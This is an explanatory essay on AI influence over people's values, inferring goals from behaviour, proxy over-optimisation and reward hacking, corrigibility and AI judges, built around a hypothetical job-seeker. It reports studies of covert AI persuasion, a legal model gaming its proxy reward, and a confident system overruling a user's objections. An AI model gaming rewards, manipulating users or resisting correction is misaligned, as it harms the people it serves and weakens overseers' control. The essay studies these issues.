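An AI that avoided all influence would have to withhold facts and experiences that people would welcome. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. This requires a way to tell them apart, and four tests seem promising: whether the person agreed beforehand, whether they approve afterwards, whether the system was open about what it was doing, and whether it offered a real range of options.

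**Prior consent.** Some people do not want an AI to influence them at all. In the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, 18% of respondents objected to AI that takes a position and tries to persuade users of it, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The other 82% did not necessarily consent, because most of them probably just wrote about something else. A system should therefore at least ask people before trying to influence them.

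Mara's consent, however, would be hard to interpret. When she asks for help deciding, she agrees to some influence, but she can't know whether the conversation will make her care less about her evenings or more about status. The system could warn her of each likely change, but a warning that people often become more ambitious might make ambition seem normal. Kanwal and Tran point out that even asking a question can affect a preference.

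Consent can also bind a person too tightly. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant follows only her earlier consent, she can never change her mind, but if it always follows her latest request, she can't use it to protect herself from temptation. Mara might similarly tell a system never to let her consider management again, and then meet a manager whose job she envies.

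**Later endorsement.** The AI developer Anthropic already uses a version of this test. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that acceptable forms of reliance are those "a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and does not want to learn how to write it.

The test works well there because using the code doesn't change what the person thinks about relying on Claude. It gives the wrong result for Bob, who will be glad he became a conspiracy theorist, and it would do the same for Mara if a system persuaded her to love the first job it found. Good help can also fail the test. If the system gives Mara accurate information and she carefully chooses a small firm that then goes bankrupt, she may regret the whole conversation even though the system did nothing wrong.

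The words "on reflection" are meant to exclude such cases, but someone must decide what sort of reflection counts. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to decide about their own lives, to consider their long-term wellbeing and to avoid encouraging dependence that isn't in their interest. Those requirements would rule out much of what could go wrong, but Claude could not use them to determine which of two good lives Mara should prefer.

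**Disclosure.** A system could tell people what it is trying to achieve. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI promoted a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant's own ranking was. It made selective comparisons, emphasised convenient criteria and repeated its reasons. The AI had more influence when it adapted the conversation to the participant's circumstances, but this did not change how trustworthy or competent people thought it was.

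The paper proposes that the screen should always show which outcome the AI is promoting, who set that objective, which personal details the AI used, and which arguments it chose because of them. If a recruitment site were steering Mara towards a job with its biggest customer, she would see that the AI had mentioned her father because the customer's office was near his house. It would be much better for her to learn this at the time than to learn it later or not at all.

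Disclosure doesn't always remove the influence. Rahman and colleagues cite research on biased writing assistants in which warnings did not stop people's attitudes from shifting. In their own experiment, there was no secret objective to disclose. A system could truthfully tell Mara that it had no preference about her career, then spend most of the conversation on promotion and salary because those subjects are common in the text it learned from. Its claim of neutrality might make her less careful than if it had said nothing.

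Suggesting several jobs to Mara makes it harder for a system to push a single one, and it can show her jobs she would never have thought of. But whoever selects the jobs can still leave out the one she would have chosen, for example through a default setting that removes every job that requires retraining.

The range of options the system shows can also favour one without hiding the others. Suppose it shows Mara the fascinating job and the duller one, then adds a third that is slightly less interesting than the fascinating job and leaves slightly less free time. Mara has no reason to choose the third, but its presence may make the fascinating job look better. Showing her every available opening would not solve the problem. Some users of DiscoverLLM found even a few options overwhelming, and Mara would probably look only at the top of a list of 10,000.

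### When a system passes every test

Suppose Mara agrees to a conversation that may change her priorities. The system tells her how it chose its examples, shows her six quite different jobs and lets her take her time. She becomes a loss adjuster and is still glad of it a year later. After another, equally open conversation, she would have become a teacher and been just as glad.

If her goal was unformed, neither conversation replaced an answer she already had, so it seems too strict to call both manipulative merely because the result depended on the system. The case would be different if the system had described loss adjusting more warmly because it earned a commission, or because people who choose that job tend to give higher ratings. She would have been just as content that year, but the system would have selected her goal for a reason that had nothing to do with her.

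This suggests that a system should also not gain from one answer rather than another. Developers could reward it for giving Mara accurate information and correctly describing what she would give up, rather than for how pleased she is with whatever she ends up wanting. That would remove its clearest incentive to influence her, but not a leaning it had learned from its training text. *Annie, Are You Okay?* therefore recommends measuring influence directly. Researchers can record a person's judgement before the conversation and see how far it moves towards the AI's position, instead of asking whether the person felt free to decide.

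How much influence is tolerable also depends on what someone is deciding and how much of the decision they hand over. Anthropic's classification of how conversations can disempower people distinguishes asking whether to send a message now from delegating every decision, and treats dependence and vulnerability as factors that make harm worse. If a system nudges Mara towards one train to an interview over another, it does little harm. If she is exhausted, talks to nobody else and asks it every night whether to resign, a similar nudge could affect her life for years. A good system would encourage her to talk to her sister or her oldest colleague, and to wait a few days before sending a resignation letter.

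## Whether a mistaken account of a goal can be caught

Suppose Mara's system wrongly concludes that she cares most about salary. If it recommends a job 300 miles from her father, she will notice the mistake within seconds. But if it only lists the better-paid local jobs first, she will see sensible options, pick one, and never learn what was further down the list. The system will then record that she took its advice. To discover this kind of error, someone has to compare the system's account of her with evidence that the account doesn't already fit.

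### How a model of a person goes wrong

A model is *misspecified* when the possibilities it includes leave out the truth. If a system assumes that Mara knows the job market, it can compare thousands of possible goals and still miss the right explanation, that she stays because of a false belief. More data will only increase its confidence in whichever wrong goal fits best. Steinhardt and Evans, who study how AI could learn human values, describe three common sources of this problem.

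The system may be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal. The system may also infer that a person who keeps forgetting passwords likes resetting them.

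The system may also miss a long-term plan. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes they just enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan but wrongly predicts three days off is right only 97% of the time, so an engineer who picks the more accurate model will pick the wrong one. The mistake becomes visible if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person will take it, while the chosen model will predict that they carry on with the boring task. Websites' records are poorly suited to revealing such plans. They might show that Mara reads course notes every evening, but probably not that she sat the exam and got a job because of it.

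Finally, the system may misidentify what the person did. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reflects the pilot's values, but software that labels it as an ordinary action assumes that it does. A system can also assume that people had options they didn't have. If it wrongly assumes that Mara's employer offers part-time work, it will treat her full-time hours as a preference.

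These mistakes can last a long time. In one simulation, a person has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for them, having it finished has an unknown utility R, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so each day of waiting looks like evidence that R is below 1. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors put a very high probability on the person not caring about the task. When the person finished it on the last day, the model treated the whole record as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it began. A model that allowed for steep discounting of the future never put the probability that high. The person finishing the task was evidence that the first model was wrong, but an assistant that had acted on that model and cancelled the task on day six would never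 have received this evidence.

### A person with circular preferences

An assistance game, in which the person helps the AI learn, does not always prevent such errors. The basic game assumes that the person always chooses the best action for their goal. The AI can still learn the right goal if the person makes random mistakes or has a slight bias, but researchers looking for weaknesses in the model found that larger inconsistencies can mislead it badly.

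Suppose that when Mara compares two jobs at a time, she prefers teaching to loss adjusting, loss adjusting to fraud investigation, and fraud investigation to teaching. When she sees all three, she picks teaching one time in six, loss adjusting two times in six and fraud investigation three times in six. The system thinks that one of two accounts of her is right, and considers them equally likely:

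| | Value of teaching | Value of loss adjusting | Value of fraud investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second account | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Showing Mara all three jobs lowers the value of the result by 1, because a longer list takes longer to read. Teaching is worth nothing to her on either account, so the system calculates a value of 10 for showing only the other two jobs and 9 for showing all three. It therefore leaves teaching out. Mara picks loss adjusting, as she always does from these two, and the system concludes that the first account is right.

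If the system had shown her all three options, she would most often have picked fraud investigation, which would have favoured the second account. One time in six she would have picked teaching, a choice that both accounts rule out, and this would have revealed that the system had misunderstood her. The system avoids this question because it calculates that the expected gain from asking is zero.

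The same thing happens even if the system can predict all her choices correctly, because in the basic game it interprets each choice as that of a perfectly rational player, whatever other information it has about people. It would also misinterpret someone giving up on a puzzle that they could solve only with a hint. Because it assumes they could have solved the puzzle, it would infer that they didn't want to, and it would never offer a hint if doing so had any downside.

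Deception is a more serious case. If a system leaves the unpaid overtime out of a job description and Mara accepts the job, the system may infer that she doesn't mind when it hides things from her, when in fact she didn't know about the overtime. An AI could avoid this mistake by using knowledge of psychology to interpret her choices, as the program of Evans and colleagues did for temptation and false beliefs. But that program could recognise only the kinds of error its designers had included.

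### Pressing too hard on an approximate goal

A slightly wrong account of a goal does more harm the harder a system searches for the highest-scoring option. Researchers call a measurable stand-in for the true goal a *proxy*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the case where raising the proxy further lowers the true reward.

Suppose Mara gives interest and free time a weight of 5 each, but the system counts only interest and gives it a weight of 10. As it searches more openings, it finds jobs that score higher and higher by its own measure:

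| Openings searched | Best job found (interest, free time) | System's score | Mara's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 6 | 50 | 55 |
| 100 | 8 and 5 | 80 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 9 and 3 | 90 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 10 and 0 | 100 | 50 |

At first, Mara benefits from the search because the system can find more interesting jobs that still leave her evenings mostly free. Eventually it can raise its score only by choosing jobs that take up all her time, and she ends up worse off than with the first ten openings.

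Großmann cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and co-authors that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Gao and co-authors trained language models against a proxy and found that true performance rose and then fell as the models moved further from their original behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a limitation of this experiment: the "true" scores came from another reward model that stood in for human judges.

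*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, which trained a model for legal reasoning and checked it against real answers. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the model appeared to improve when judged by its proxy reward alone, which rose from −0.350 to −0.088, but its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison on 320 examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

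*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why a proxy often works early in training and fails later. Strong optimisation leads a model to produce unusual outputs, and the evaluator's training included few examples like them. In Mara's case, a system that learned her tastes from ordinary office jobs has little basis for judging the extreme jobs at the top of its list.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always make performance decline. For instance, a system that overrates every job by 20 points will still rank them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error of this kind to argue that the effect depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages. It also cites 2025 research in which performance could improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

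An engineer who can measure the true goal can stop the search at the best point. In the table, that point is 100 openings. If Mara hasn't decided how much her evenings matter, nobody can fill in the table's last column.

### Whether a confident AI would accept correction

Even a badly mistaken system does limited damage if it stops when Mara objects. In the off-switch game, a system that estimated only a 60% chance that a job would suit Mara had a reason to let her decide, because her answer would give it more information about what she wanted.

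That reason weakens as the system becomes more confident. Let p be the probability, according to the system, that the job is good for her, and q the probability that she judges it correctly. If a good job is worth +10 and a bad one −10, the expected values are

accepting without asking = 20p − 10

proposing and letting her decide = 10(p + q − 1)

When p is at least 0.5, proposing is better only if q is greater than p, so the system should ask Mara only if she is more likely to be right than it is. If she is right 90% of the time, a system that is 95% sure will accept the job for her, even if it expects her to object.

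Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an AI has learned everything it can from a person's behaviour, the person's objections give it no new information, and so no reason to stop. Any remaining uncertainty that the person can't help it resolve gives it no reason to defer either.

One could defend this as how a good adviser should behave, but only if the system's confidence is justified. If it really is right 95% of the time and Mara 90%, she gets better results when it overrules her. But a misspecified model can be very confident and wrong, as in the circular case, where a single choice convinced the system. Such a system would overrule Mara when she most needed to correct it.

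The system could allow for this possibility. Suppose its model makes it 99% sure about the job, but there is a 20% chance that the whole model is wrong, in which case its judgement is no better than a coin toss. Its overall confidence should then be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%, so it should ask her after all. But the 20% can't come from the model, because it is the chance that the truth lies outside the model.

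The system could also treat her goals as changeable, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. If there is a 5% chance each week that the right answer about the job reverses, a system that starts out 99% sure will be less than 90% sure after two weeks, and should ask again. But it would need to know how quickly people's goals change, and if it overestimates the rate, it may never learn much about them.

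Developers can avoid the calculation by making it a rule that the system accepts correction. Christiano's assistant stops when its user says so, and OpenAI's revised Model Spec contains a similar principle. Such a system will sometimes obey a mistaken instruction. In a job search, this does less harm than ignoring a correct one, because Mara can usually find another opening if she wrongly rejects a good one, but may not get her old job back if the system wrongly resigns for her. However, current models don't reliably follow every rule their developers write, and people can correct a system's mistake only if they notice it.

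### Four ways to check

Mara or a developer could check the system's account of her by testing it on choices it hasn't seen, asking her again, comparing different methods, or waiting to find out whether she approves of the result. Each check can miss a serious error:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | An account that fits past choices but fails on new ones | A wrong account that predicts the same choices as the right one |
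| Repeated questioning | Unstable answers, and circular preferences if the questions cover every pair | A false belief that affects every answer |
| Agreement between methods | An error in only one method, such as taking a reflex for a choice | An error that the methods share |
| Later endorsement | A result the person dislikes, such as a miserable job | Better options they never saw, and any change the AI made to their standards |

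Held-out choices are most informative when they come from unfamiliar situations. If all of them come from the 99 boring days, the account in which the person enjoys boredom will pass easily. To detect over-optimisation, a developer should test the system on the jobs it ranks highest, because its scores may be accurate for average jobs but badly wrong for the highest-ranked ones.

Testing an account of a goal in a very wide range of situations may still not reveal that it is mistaken. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in many tests, but it would be wrong to conclude that an assistant should offer him cigarettes.

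A test that checks only average scores can also miss errors in ranking. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI and human judgements of research proposals and found that an AI's scores could be close to the human average while its ranking of the proposals differed from people's. A system may likewise give Mara's jobs about the right scores on average but recommend the wrong one.

Asking her repeatedly would show whether her answers depend on the day of the week. But people can stick to an arbitrary first answer, as the participants who priced unpleasant noises seem to have done. Consistent answers are therefore only weak evidence that the system has found a settled goal.

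Comparing methods works best when they fail for different reasons. If Mara's record suggests that she likes her job but she says she dreads Mondays, the system has a reason to ask more. If she believes that nobody over forty gets hired elsewhere, however, she may both stay at the insurer and say she wants to stay, so her record and her answer won't conflict. A second language model may not help either, because models tend to make similar mistakes.

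Mara's later endorsement would draw on her experience of the job, but it comes late and luck can distort it. Großmann compares the problem to negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known beforehand and not simply by how it turned out. A system could apply the same principle by writing down what it thinks Mara wants and asking her to confirm it before it acts. If her new employer went bankrupt a year later, she could check the note to see whether the system had misunderstood her or she had been unlucky.

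A trial can combine several of these checks. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have thought for longer, consulted experts or tried the options. If Mara spent a week in each of two jobs, she would be better informed, and the system could compare its predictions with her reactions in a new setting. The trial would be less conclusive if she had no settled goal, since the first job might change how she judged the second.

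### Using an AI as the judge

People can't check every recommendation made to millions of users, so developers may want another AI to do it. That AI would have to judge cases where nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge such cases, using proposals for AI safety research.

Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The models had to predict which of the two the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, which is only narrowly better than chance (50%) because the margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage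 points. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Human experts would be right an estimated 77% of the time, based on the scores of other researchers.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that had prompted them, although the models had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 judged 69% of the other 74 pairs correctly, and it did better when it reasoned for longer, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

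The human judgements were also less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise this figure, but agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about afterwards. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and others because researchers expected different experimental results or weighed novelty and practicality differently. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little reasoning and no web search. More time might have improved both the researchers' and the model's judgements.

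Models do better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models chose and interpreted experiments on eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same result. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

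Training on people's judgements may help with the harder cases. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models trained on scientists' preferences predicted which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher 62–69% of the time, while pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other 61% of the time. Models can evidently learn some of what looks like taste.

All these tests measure research judgement, so they are only indirect evidence about personal goals. Experts who compare research proposals share many standards, and someone can often run the experiment later to see who was right. Mara can try two jobs for a week each, but she can't live through ten years of both and compare them. Still, the tests give a reason not to rely on an AI judge merely because it is excellent at mathematics or programming.
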